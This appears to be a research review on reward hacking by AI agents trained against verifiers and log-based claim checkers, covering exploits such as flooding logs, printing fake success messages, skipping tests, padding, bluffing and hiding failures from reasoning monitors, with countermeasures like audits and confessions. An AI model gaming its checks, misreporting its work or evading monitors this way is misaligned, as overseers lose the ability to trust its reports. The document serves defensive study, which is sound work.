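The exploitation rate can rise while the number of wrong credits falls. If 40 of 100 new credits are wrong at one checkpoint and 33 of 50 are wrong at a later one, the rate rises from 40% to 66%. This happens mainly because the policy is running out of real improvements. A developer should read the rate together with the counts and the panel's score.

The panel makes mistakes too. When the researchers compared the judges with human experts, the panel members' macro-F1 scores were between 79.4 and 81.3 and the strong verifier's was just over 80, so some of the exploitation attributed to the strong verifier may be panel error. The weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Each training run used only one random seed.

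### The same mistakes, more often

The researchers sorted 53,447 cases in which a verifier wrongly gave credit by type of error. In 36.0%, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it, and in 29.4% it accepted a related statement in place of the required one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

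If the same holds for claim checkers, a test suite built before training could cover most of the relevant mistakes, though it couldn't predict how common they would become. Some exploits won't be in the suite, as the medical policy that switched to Chinese illustrates.

A panel that applies the same criteria as the training verifier can't detect problems those criteria leave out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the criteria, the same kinds of judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers covered more but were less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. A panel that checks an agent's report claim by claim would also miss skipped tests that the report never mentions. Some panel members should therefore read the whole report and say what they would conclude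 from it.

Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a checker that applied its rules exactly. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, they trained models to follow instructions such as starting every sentence with a given word. A program checked whether each answer complied, and a separate language model judged whether it had any real content. Shortcut answers, such as very brief text or strings of placeholders, rose from 4.5% before training to 40.1% at the end. In a closer audit of answers that passed the final check, 73.5% relied on shortcuts. Because the program had made no mistakes in checking its rules, only an audit of the answers it passed could reveal the problem.

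### How large the samples need to be

Small samples can hide a real decline. If half the reports are accurate, an estimate from a random sample of 300 has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a fall in the true reward from 0.50 to 0.45 could easily go unnoticed. Using the same tasks at every checkpoint removes some of the noise.

A developer can get a more precise comparison by also keeping the logs fixed. Each version of the policy would receive the same stored logs with planted failures and write a report on each one. The developer already knows which claims are false, so doesn't need a panel to settle them. If later versions make more false claims and the checker accepts more of them, the policy's reporting must have changed, since the logs are the same. This test can't detect flooding, which requires the policy to create its own log.

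The rubric researchers also found a signal that needs no judges. They gave the policy the criteria, had it write answers, and then measured how much less likely those answers became when the criteria were removed. In all four main runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. An agent's report has no list of criteria for each task, so a developer would have to find a substitute, perhaps a general instruction to report failures, and test whether the signal still works.

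### When the full log isn't enough

Even a panel that reads the whole log may lack the evidence it needs. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) studied agents that earned benchmark credit by routes the tasks didn't allow. Their collection contains 456 human-reviewed runs. They tested whether a detector could distinguish runs in which the agent used a weakness in the task from runs in which the weakness was present but unused. A detector that saw only the transcript was 36% accurate, while BenchShield, which also collects records from the software that runs the benchmark, was 96% accurate.

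According to Zheng and colleagues, a transcript can leave out which files the system made available, which of the agent's changes took effect, what the grading program received and where the score came from. In one theorem-proving task, the agent's submission included a setting that turned off part of the proof check. The grader ran in a separate environment and followed its instructions, but gave full marks to an invalid proof.

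The gap between 36% and 96% also depends on how good the transcript detector was, and the cases involved were attempts to earn benchmark credit rather than false reports. But an ordinary coding log could have the same weakness. If the test runner loads an old build of the payment module and prints "212 passed", and the log doesn't record which build it loaded, three judges could read every passage and agree on the wrong verdict.

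A developer can check the outcome of a sample of runs by building the final code in a clean environment and running the tests there. This shows whether the tests pass, but not whether the agent ran them, so checking claims about the agent's actions still depends on what the surrounding software recorded.

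## Retrieving evidence in ways that are harder to game

Most ways of making retrieval harder to game reduce the agent's influence over either the search query or the text being searched. Nobody has published a run that trains a policy on the verdicts of a log checker that uses these methods, so any claim about how well the methods resist exploitation is a prediction.

### Queries the agent didn't write

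The simplest change is to run a second search for each claim, using words that the log would contain if the claim were false. Searching for the claim "212 tests passed" retrieves the early clean run. Searching for "failed" gives that run a score of 0 and the final run, "3 failed, 209 passed", a score of 3.9 under the simplified BM25 formula. Rewording the claim no longer helps the agent much, because the second query stays the same.

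In that log, however, 40 passages contain "failed", and under the same assumptions they all score 3.9, so if the retriever keeps four of them at random, the final run has a one in ten chance of reaching the judge. The checker could take the latest matches first, which would include the final run unless four later passages also contain the word. But the agent has innocent reasons to print "failed" when it works on a payment module, because the code handles failed payments. The second search also roughly doubles what the judge has to read. Repair logs are full of failures that the agent went on to fix, and these may lead the judge to reject true claims.

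The checker can also choose its queries by the type of claim instead of using the claim's wording as the query. For every claim about tests, it looks up the last test command, the result, and the files that changed afterwards, so "All tests pass" and "212 tests passed" retrieve the same passages. The wording still affects how claims are sorted, though, and the checker might not classify "the refund work is in good shape" as a claim about tests. Somebody also has to write the queries for each type of claim, or pay for a model to write them each time.

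### Machine records and the finished work

The surrounding software can keep machine records in a separate index with one row per command. Each row gives the time, the exit code, the files that changed, and how many tests passed, failed or did not run. For a claim about tests, the checker looks up the last row that describes a test run. Flooding the log doesn't affect that lookup, and the agent's notes aren't in the index. In the example where the agent skipped 14 refund tests, the total would fall from 212 to 198 between rows, which would at least be a reason for the checker to investigate.

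The index is reliable only if the program that fills it records the right evidence. A script that prints "All 212 tests passed" even when tests fail normally exits with code 0, which signals success. The program therefore has to record the exit code of the test runner that the script calls. It also has to get the test counts directly from the runner, because any script can print a convincing summary. Each tool needs its own parser, and some work, such as writing a market analysis, leaves few machine records to index.

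LEDGER, the review tool by Kim and colleagues, saves an event before and after each tool call in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These events may not cover every way the agent can act, so LEDGER also keeps a full copy of the session transcript and lists any rows it couldn't interpret. The agent must not be able to change the index. *From Agent Traces to Trust* treats a record's origin and its protection against changes as separate properties, and found that few of the systems it reviewed reported logs that would reveal tampering.

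For a claim about an outcome, the checker can inspect the finished work. It can rerun the linter whose errors the agent filtered out, or run the tests on the final code. Neither a long log nor a printed success message changes the result. But the checker has to restore the original test settings first, or it will skip the same 14 tests. Rerunning everything for every report would also slow down training, and the finished work often can't show how the agent produced it.

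### Following leads and reading whole logs

The main retrieval measure against distributed failures is to search repeatedly, with each query building on what the last one found. Each search requires another model call, so the developer has to limit the number of searches. A policy could learn to leave failures that take more searches to establish than the limit allows.

Reading every passage avoids the ranking problem, but the judge has to read far more text. For the five claims in the payment report, a retriever that returns four passages per claim gives the judge about 5,000 tokens, while the whole log has 512,000. Reading one log in 100 in full would double the average amount of text the judge reads, and reading one in 20 would multiply it by six.

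Scanning at these rates does little to discourage false claims. If the checker scanned one log in 20 and the scan never missed anything, a false claim that now passes 82% of the time would still pass 78% of the time. The scan is more useful as a measurement. If it finds many false claims that ordinary retrieval let through, and their number grows during training, the developer has evidence that the policy is benefiting from the retrieval gap.

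The scan needs a second stage, in which a judge reads all the flagged passages together, in order, before deciding. If a model reads passages one at a time and wrongly flags one in 1,000, a log of 2,000 passages has an 86% chance of at least one false alarm. Even with the second stage, the scan can miss a failure spread across several passages.

### How Sauron investigates a run

Sauron, the verifier by Sanayei and colleagues, combines several of these measures. It grades an agent's run against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. In their worked example, a user asks a personal assistant agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies that it has updated the report. The log of the run has 51 events, including 19 tool calls, and the rubric has 30 criteria.

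The investigation has five steps:

1. **Grouping:** a small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence. It also writes a short summary of the run, which Sauron may use to decide where to look but not as evidence.
2. **Searching:** for each group, a model called the investigator searches the log and the final state. It chooses each query in light of what it has already found. No query can return more than 24,000 characters.
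3. **Citing:** the investigator writes down each finding as a claim with a source location, such as a log event or a value in a saved file.
4. **Checking:** separate software fetches the source from that location. It compares exact values by program. For anything that needs interpretation, a model sees only the claim and the cited text, without the investigator's reasoning.
5. **Deciding:** Sauron accepts a verdict only if checked claims support it. If the investigator runs out of budget, any criterion still open counts as unmet.

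One criterion requires the Amazon total in the saved report to match the account data. The investigator finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the data the agent retrieved. Neither figure looks wrong alone, so a search for supporting evidence could easily have stopped at the first. Another criterion is whether the agent consulted the user's Chase account before reporting the total. The investigator reuses the account lookup it just found, locates the reporting event and confirms that the lookup came first.

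Sauron doesn't treat an unsuccessful search as proof that something never happened, so it checks every recorded tool call to show that the agent never used a certain tool. When a criterion contains a word such as "all" or "every" and belongs to a large group, Sauron uses a separate model call to check whether the evidence covers the whole set. If the evidence shows that a suite has 212 tests, a clean run of 198 should fail this check for the claim "the full suite passes".

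Other rules can still be exploited. A direct read of a log event returns only the first 6,000 characters, so a long list of passing tests could push the summary line past the cutoff. The investigator can request the rest, but it has to detect that something is missing. The isolated check doesn't protect against planted text either. If a script prints "All 212 tests passed" and the investigator cites that line as proof, the cited text does support the claim. The investigator is instructed never to accept something only because the agent claims it, but here the agent's claim looks like tool output.

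Sauron's criteria come from a rubric that people prepared for the task, so an agent can't avoid a criterion by leaving a subject out of its report. A claim checker takes its claims from the report, so it would lose this protection unless the developer also gave it a list of required topics.

### What Sauron caught on finished runs

Sanayei and colleagues first tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant runs by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. Human annotators had judged 2,586 criteria and marked roughly 30% as unmet. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron had an F1 score of 0.96 for finding unmet criteria, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, the strongest alternative. Gandalf also investigates with tools, but it has access only to the final state and the agent's reply. The gap was wider on criteria about how the agent did its work, where Sauron scored 0.97 and Gandalf 0.90.

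Sauron disagreed with the annotators on 65 criteria, wrongly marking 44 as unmet and 21 as met. Most of the disagreements arose because Sauron read a criterion more literally than people did. One criterion gave a billing date of May 22, 2026, and Sauron rejected a report that said only "May 22". All but three disagreements were about the meaning of a criterion rather than the evidence. Only two arose because the investigator ran out of budget, so we can learn little from this test about what happens when a policy makes evidence hard to find.

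Grading the 100 runs with Sauron cost $297.69 using GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with $388.25 for Gandalf. If Sauron were used as a reward, a training step with 256 similar runs would cost about $760, and 500 steps would cost about $380,000. Using GPT-5.6 Luna instead would reduce the cost of 500 steps to about $10,000, but Luna made more errors, with an F1 score of 0.91 on the same criteria. A developer would have to decide whether a policy could learn to exploit the additional errors.

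The second was a test that paired each of 637 injected faults with a clean control. The 13 types of fault included a claim about something the agent never did, a tool result changed from success to error, and a value that was missing although the tool had reported saving it. The table includes versions of two rival verifiers that received the full log. Autorubric judges from text alone and can't inspect the final state.

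| Verifier | Faults detected | False alarms on clean controls | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |
| Autorubric with the full log | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Gandalf with the full log | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |
| Gandalf without the log | 52% | 43% | $0.67 |

Gandalf with the full log could inspect both the log and the stored data, but when the data contradicted what the agent had reported, it flagged clean controls more often than faulty runs. Sauron did worst on events in the wrong order, where its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate was 0.69, compared with at least 0.90 for every other type of fault. Autorubric with the full log scored 1.00 on these cases. Sauron's weakness on event order is a concern for checking coding agents, because the checker has to notice when an edit came after the last test run.

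The suite was also easier than a real report in that each run had a single criterion, aimed at the behaviour the fault affected, which narrowed the verifier's search. None of the 13 fault types involved flooding the log or wording a claim to suit a retriever.

The researchers removed parts of Sauron one at a time to find out which ones mattered, grading 860 criteria from both tests. The full version scored 0.96.

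| Change to Sauron | Change in F1 | Cost relative to the full version |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the log | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Whole log given to the investigator | +0.01 | 3.03 |
| No model check of interpretive claims | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| No checking of claims at all | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Exact values checked by a model instead of a program | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| A separate investigation for each criterion | −0.01 | 1.63 |
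| No summary of the run | 0.00 | 1.15 |

The large drop without the log is good evidence against relying only on the final state. Bounded queries mainly saved money. Reading the whole log was slightly more accurate but cost three times as much. The logs in the main test were short, with a median of 53 events.

The savings also disappear when a criterion covers the whole log. On TRAIL, a collection of real agent errors, Sauron checked whether a log contained any error of a given kind. It beat both other methods but cost about twice as much as either when all three used GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking a claim such as "the run finished without errors" would require the same kind of search.

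All of these tests graded fixed runs, so no agent changed its behaviour in response to Sauron's verdicts. A detection rate of 97% therefore does not mean that Sauron would catch 97% of the failures of a policy trained against it. Sanayei and colleagues warn that text an agent writes to sway the verifier could still mislead the model-based checks, and they leave the use of Sauron as a reward to future work.

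### Evidence that the agent selects

A checker could avoid much of the searching if the agent had to attach evidence to each claim. For "all tests pass", the agent would cite the output of a particular test run, and the checker would read that output. A claim with no source would fail. The checker would also be less likely to reject an accurate report whose evidence the retriever would have missed. But the agent could cite a clean run from before its last edit, which would appear to support the claim even if the edit had broken the tests.

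In VeriGraph, the data-analysis system by Jin and colleagues, the software records the calculations, but the agent still chooses which results to describe and how. If a description is misleading, a reviewer can at least find the exact link where it went wrong.

They also trained the agent with reinforcement learning, using a reward with three parts. The first was the share of steps in which the agent's code ran without error. The second was the average score of its inferences, with +1 for each that a separate verifier accepted and −0.5 for each it rejected. The third was a model's score for the answer and its supporting evidence. The table compares this reward with one based only on the outcome.

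| Training | Claims with recoverable support | Overall task score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example runs only | 85.29% | 70.42 |
| Then reinforcement learning on the outcome only | 76.46% | 65.35 |
| Then reinforcement learning on all three parts | 87.61% | 73.68 |

This is evidence from actual training that rewarding the links can preserve traceability that an outcome reward erodes. It doesn't show that the agent chose its evidence fairly, because support is measured only by whether the attached evidence backs the claim. Answers can also be bad even when support is high. When the researchers left complete example runs out of the imitation stage, 95.01% of claims had recoverable support, but the overall task score was 37.78.

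Averaging the inference reward may also encourage padding. An agent whose only inference is rejected gets an inference reward of −0.5. If it adds nine trivial inferences that the verifier accepts, the reward rises to 0.85. Jin and colleagues do not report this behaviour, but policies have learned to pad factual answers under similarly averaged rewards.

LEDGER uses a separate model, called a tracer, to read the working agent's session and link claims to files, commands and checks. The agent itself works as usual. In one case study, an agent added a path-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. The first version passed the tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handled missing nodes, added a safeguard and ran the tests again. In its final message, the agent mentioned one passing run, while LEDGER's graph showed which run had tested which behaviour.

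A separate tracer chooses the evidence instead of the agent, though the agent's messages may still influence that choice. The tracer can also make mistakes. Kim and colleagues separate the parsed records, which a program extracts by fixed rules, from the links, which a model infers and which can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They present two case studies but no accuracy figures, and they designed the graph to help human reviewers. A developer who used its links as a reward would rely on them much more heavily than a reviewer would.

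A compromise is to let the agent cite evidence and have the checker search for related events. If the agent cites a test run, the checker looks up every later edit and every later run of the same command. This takes little work because it needs only the order of events and the names of files and commands. It should catch outdated results in particular. It would not catch a linter command that had removed its own error messages unless the checker also read the command. Nobody has tested whether a policy would find other favourable evidence to cite.

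### Verdicts on shortened logs

Summarising the log before checking it would also save money, but it can remove evidence the judge needs. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how often this changes the verdict. Seven models, each using four judging methods, assessed finished agent runs from four benchmarks in their original form and in three reduced forms. One reduced form combined several operations into a single step, another hid work that the agent had supposedly delegated, and the third replaced older history with a marker.

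When operations were combined, judges lost 31.0% of the verdicts they had gotten right on the original log. They lost 30.9% when delegated work was hidden and 20.3% when older history was missing. A verdict counted as lost if it became wrong or the judge no longer gave a usable one. Restoring the missing detail recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived.

Some verdicts were lost because the judges' answers were unstable, not because evidence was missing. In a smaller experiment with two models and two benchmarks, asking the judges again without adding anything recovered 23% to 33% of lost verdicts. Restoring the names and order of the actions recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring everything recovered 74% to 83%. A log that keeps only the names of commands therefore leaves out much of what a judge needs.

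The four methods failed in different ways. With combined operations, judges that gave a direct verdict changed 15.8% of their correct verdicts to wrong ones and almost never abstained. Judges that first had to identify their evidence were wrong in 10.6% of cases and gave no verdict in 24.0%. In a claim checker, the default rule would decide the cases without a verdict, so abstaining could either let false claims through or reject true ones, depending on the rule.

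Letting the judge request more of the log did not solve the problem. Judges with this option lost 25.0% of correct verdicts when operations were combined, compared with 16.4% for direct judgement. The comparison is imperfect because each method started from a different set of correct verdicts, but it suggests that a judge doesn't always request more of the log when it should. A checker that relies on follow-up searches runs the same risk.

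A developer who shortens logs should keep the originals and the logs of any subagents, so that the checker can fetch the missing parts. If the checker can't see the subagents' logs, a policy might learn to delegate the work most likely to fail. This is a prediction, because Sheshanarayana and Goli used fixed runs in which no agent had a reason to hide anything.

### The agent's private reasoning

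Many models write out private reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This reasoning can contain unusually direct evidence. For example, an agent might reason that three tests still fail, that fixing them would take too long, and that it will report success anyway. A checker that read this would catch the false claim even if the test output never reached the judge.

Using that verdict as a reward can teach the policy to hide its failures. Suppose two runs end in the same false claim, but only one contains reasoning that admits the failure. The checker rejects that run and passes the other. Training then makes both the admission and the false claim that followed it less likely, but reinforces the run that made the claim without the admission. The policy can therefore raise its score either by reporting honestly or by leaving the failure out of its reasoning. Sanayei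 and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide evidence of reward hacking.

According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company's automated graders do not see a model's private reasoning during reinforcement learning. Developers can make mistakes in enforcing such a rule, and in earlier OpenAI training some graders did have access to that reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

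It is safer to remove the agent's private reasoning from the log before retrieval, so that the claim checker judges claims by what the agent did and what the tools returned. Developers can still read the reasoning in a sample of runs to look for false claims the checker missed, as long as what they find doesn't affect the reward. They have to remove the reasoning deliberately, because logging tools may collect it by default. For example, LEDGER's records include summaries of the agent's reasoning whenever the session provides them.

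## What the reward pays for missing evidence and for admitted failure

However good the retriever is, a checker will find no decisive evidence about some claims, so its default rule determines their reward. It can pass every claim that no evidence contradicts or, as Sauron does, fail every claim that no evidence supports.

### Passing or failing by default

Suppose, with invented figures, that a checker finds support for 70% of true claims and never finds evidence against a true claim. For false claims, it finds a contradiction in 50% of cases, apparent support in 20%, and nothing decisive in 30%. The table shows the average reward under each rule, and under a compromise that gives a reward of 0.5 for an "undetermined" verdict.

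| | Pass unless contradicted | "Undetermined" pays 0.5 | Fail unless supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| False claim, before training | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| False claim, once flooding cuts the contradictions found to 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| False claim, once printed success messages supply support for every undecided claim | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Before training, a true claim earns 0.50 more reward than a false one in every column, so testing the rules on the untrained policy's reports gives no reason to prefer one over another. Flooding then shrinks the difference to 0.10 if the checker passes claims by default, but leaves it unchanged if the checker fails them. Printed success messages shrink it to 0.20, but only if the checker fails claims by default.

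The rule that rewards flooding should also reward filtering out error messages, and the rule that rewards printing a success message should also reward quoting an old test result. Passing claims by default would also reward claims about things the agent never tested. These are all predictions for agent logs.

Training results suggest that passing answers by default can work for factual questions. The model trained by Chen, Asai and colleagues learned to say "I don't know", which no document can contradict, when it was unsure, and it gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on one question set and 21.7% fewer on another. But the researchers had discarded every training question with fewer than three retrieved documents, because sparse evidence is often not enough to check an answer. An agent influences how much evidence its logs contain, so if a developer discarded runs with little evidence, the agent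 could keep its failures out of training by logging less.

Failing claims by default when no evidence is found hurts honest agents more. In the table, 30% of true claims earn no reward because the retriever missed the evidence. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a report with four true claims would pass only 24% of the time, so the policy has a reason to make fewer claims. *Only Say What You Know* describes a reward for supported claims, with added terms for detail and relevance to prevent very short answers, but policies trained with such rewards have learned to pad their answers.

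The rule is especially likely to penalize honest statements about missing work. If an agent writes "I did not test the page on a phone", a search for support finds nothing because the log has no entry for a test that never happened. A developer could require support for claims of success and accept admissions unless evidence contradicts them. The policy might then learn to add "I did not fully verify this" to everything, including work it had verified.

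### Paying for "undetermined"

If a third verdict earns any reward between 0 and 1, the difference in reward between true and false claims is a weighted average of the differences under the two default rules. A third verdict therefore gives some protection against both flooding and printed success messages, but less against each than whichever default rule handles that exploit better.

The reward for an undetermined verdict also goes to statements that nobody can check, such as "The refund logic is now more robust," which would come back undetermined every time. With the table's starting figures, that sentence earns more than a false claim of success once the reward for an undetermined verdict exceeds about 0.29. A true, checkable claim still earns more on average, so an agent gains from the vague sentence mainly when its work has failed.

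Researchers have seen models learn to refuse too often in training when the reward for declining to answer is too high. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduced KnowRL, a method that gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. A model that is right with probability p gets an average reward of 3p − 1 by answering, which exceeds the reward for declining only if p is above two-thirds. Every run that used the published learning rate, or skipped an initial stage of fine-tuning, collapsed into refusing. A run that kept the initial stage did not collapse, but the model released by KnowRL's developers still declined most questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers.

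Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that how a policy fails depends on what the reward favors. They trained policies against two reward models, networks that predict how people would rate an answer. Neither could verify facts, but one gave higher scores to confident details and the other to displays of diligence. Policies trained against the first invented details 97% to 100% of the time when asked about studies, laws and towns that did not exist. Policies trained against the second did so only 17% and 30% of the time, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer. A coding agent might similarly learn to write "run the full suite to confirm the fix", which sounds careful but contains no claim about whether the fix works.

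Excessive reward can also affect the checker itself if a developer trains one. *Veri-R1* (2025) trained a model to label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The model earned the full label reward for "supported" or "refuted" only if it had found all the reference evidence. The third label had no such condition, because those cases often have no explicit evidence to find. A checker trained this way might favour the third label when its search goes badly, which would leave more claims to the default rule.

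### OpenAI's confession experiment

A checker can confirm that all tests pass only by ruling out a failure anywhere in the finished work. An admission that three tests fail is easier to confirm because the checker needs only one passage, which it can retrieve using the words in the admission. Even a weak checker should therefore recognise many honest admissions.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment based on a similar idea, in which the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. OpenAI used a system message to ask the model to list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether it had followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty. That score never affected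 the reward for the main answer, so the model could admit a failure without lowering that reward. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%.

In another run, OpenAI deliberately used the same weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The task, described in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the policy learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the weak judge's scores for the answers rose while their accuracy, as measured by a stronger evaluator, fell.

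The confessions improved over the same period. In the example, the model confessed that it had labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without meeting the required word counts. By the end of training, it confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the instructions. Its confessions also remained accurate when it had followed the instructions, so it hadn't simply learned to confess to everything.

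Barak and colleagues explain the difference by comparing probabilities. If an honest solution to a programming problem has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, the trick earns more reward. Now suppose a false confession fools the judge 50% of the time. Even with a judge this easily fooled, an honest confession earns more reward if the judge confirms honest confessions more than 50% of the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to exactly what it did wrong.

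### How far the result carries over

The argument applies only to failures that the model recognises. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. An agent that ran its tests in the wrong directory and believed the result would not know it had anything to admit. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about but not to problems nobody thought to ask about.

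One public criticism was that the untrained model may already have been honest. The tests provoked bad answers, not dishonest confessions, so the improvement could have come from learning to describe ambiguous cases in the way the grader rewarded. The researchers agreed that GPT-5 Thinking confessed quite well before training, and they found no intentional omissions when they analysed the untrained model's errors. They replied that the main results measured whether a confession described the bad behaviour, not whether it scored well with the training grader, and that confessions had become more precise.

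A later comparison by Barak and colleagues fits both views. The largest change after training was that the model more often said its bad behaviour had broken an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. Confessions appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a penalty for scoring well.

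The experiments therefore give good evidence that training against a weak judge can leave honest confessions intact, but weaker evidence that it can make a dishonest model honest. A direct test of the second claim would start with a policy that often denies its failures, use a weak judge to reward its confessions, and check whether the denials disappear.

An ordinary agent report also lacks the separation of rewards that OpenAI relied on, because the same text tells the user what happened and may earn credit for finished work. Suppose an accepted report earns 1, plus a bonus B if it claims that the work is finished. Let v be the probability that the checker confirms an honest admission, and t the probability that it accepts a false claim of success. Admitting the failure earns more only if

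v > t(1 + B)

With v at 0.9 and t at 0.46, honesty earns more reward than the false claim for any bonus up to about 0.96. If the evidence is harder to retrieve and t rises to 0.82, a bonus of 0.10 is enough for the false claim to earn more. A developer who wants OpenAI's result to carry over should score admissions in a separate output and keep them out of the task reward. The main report might still be false, as the main answers were in OpenAI's experiment, but the developer could tell.

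### How much an admission must earn

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied how the size of the reward for an honest answer affects bluffing. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a short program works. The answer "correct" earns b without any check. The answer "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the program demonstrably fails. If the model's examples work with probability p, then on a buggy program the honest answer earns pr on average and the bluff earns b. Honesty should survive if

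pr / b > 1

In the payment repair, b would be the average reward for falsely claiming success, and p would be the rate at which the checker confirms an admission of failure.

The experiments trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on programs, logic problems and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in constant bluffing, and some runs just below 1 also recovered. On logic problems at a ratio of 0.95, honesty in four runs fell to lows of between 6% and 48%, then climbed back to between 68% and 85%. Four control runs rewarded honest answers at random, at the checker's initial average rate, and all four collapsed. The checker, by contrast, rewarded only valid proofs, so the models got better at producing them and p rose. For agent reports, this suggests rewarding only admissions that the checker has confirmed.

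Early measurements can mislead in either direction. A model that learns to answer "correct" on correct programs becomes more likely to give that answer on buggy ones too. At a ratio of 1.25, one code model recognised only 26% of buggy programs after ten steps. In a repeat run without the correct programs, it recognised 92%, but by step 30 it was calling every correct program buggy. An agent that learns to report success on tasks it has completed may similarly start to report success more often on tasks it hasn't.

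Rewarding honesty too heavily also did harm. At a ratio of 2, the two code models labeled 79% and 78% of correct programs correct after 100 steps, about the same as before training. At a ratio of 3, they labeled only 45% and 52% correct. The checker never accepted a counterexample to a correct program, but the models still answered "buggy" more often. An agent rewarded too heavily for admitting failure might report failures that never happened, or leave a small bug in place so it could admit to it. The second possibility is a prediction, and a developer can reduce the risk by rewarding an accurate claim of success at least as much as an admission.

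Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward and cutting it once p has risen. On the harder logic problems, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest. At the same ratio, models trained without the generous phase fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended between 20% and 47%. The researchers left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold, so a developer using standard GRPO can't simply copy the ratio.

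The researchers also tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on models that had collapsed into bluffing on the easier logic problems. Given one problem of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time, even though they had fitted it before training. The models' answers no longer reflected a distinction that their activations still encoded, and a confession could bring out this kind of falsehood.

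### Penalties for length

Penalizing the agent for each line of log would discourage flooding, but it would also discourage useful testing and encourage the agent to filter its output, as in the linter case. If the checker also passes claims by default, an agent that logs less both avoids the penalty and leaves less evidence against itself. Requiring support for claims of success would partly offset this.

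When Wang and colleagues penalised long answers, the average answer shrank to 152 tokens. Two judge models preferred these answers to the untrained model's 60.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% after training with no penalty. They tested chat answers, so their results don't measure the effect on agent logs. A penalty only for repeated output would not apply to the first full test run, but a policy could avoid the penalty by varying the output slightly.

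### Occasional audits with larger penalties

Another option is to audit a small share of reports thoroughly and penalise the false ones more heavily. Wang and colleagues compared audits with the same expected penalty (the chance of an audit times the size of the penalty). With a 2% chance of an audit and a penalty of 50, judges preferred the trained model's answers 67.2% of the time, barely more than with no audits. This rose to 71.4% with a 20% chance and a penalty of 5. The rare, large penalties produced extreme training signals, so a few penalised answers dominated each update.

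They also tried auditing only answers on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. This worked about as well per audit as random selection, but 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the threshold. The difference from random audits was not statistically clear, but it is a first hint that a policy can learn to keep its answers just outside a predictable audit rule.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found that random audits could fail to stop cheating. Their policies solved programming problems and had already learned to replace the grader's tests with their own in about a quarter of answers. A stronger check then examined about a third of the answers that had passed. When the researchers chose groups of answers at random, cheating rose to between 36% and 52%. When they kept the same penalties but started with the groups in which the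 fewest answers had passed, cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps, with about half as many checks. As on the hard problems in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a false pass earns the most reward when few other answers in its group pass, so checking those groups first removes the strongest incentive to cheat.

The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, lowering the reward for a caught cheat to 0 teaches the policy nothing when every pass in the group was a cheat, because all the answers then have the same reward. Giving the cheats −1 instead reverses the original push toward cheating. When the eight groups with the lowest pass rates were audited at each step, cheating remained at 46% with a reward of 0 but fell to 0.04% with −1.

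Much larger penalties can backfire under GRPO. If one answer in a group of 16 is penalized, dividing by the standard deviation keeps its advantage from falling below −3.75, however large the penalty. The other 15 answers, including any cheats the audit missed, each get an advantage of nearly +0.25.

The two studies are consistent on random audits. Li and colleagues also tried random audits in another programming task. They scaled up the penalty to compensate for unchecked answers and left out the division by the standard deviation. Those audits did suppress cheating, but the models ended 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than models whose lowest-pass groups had been audited.

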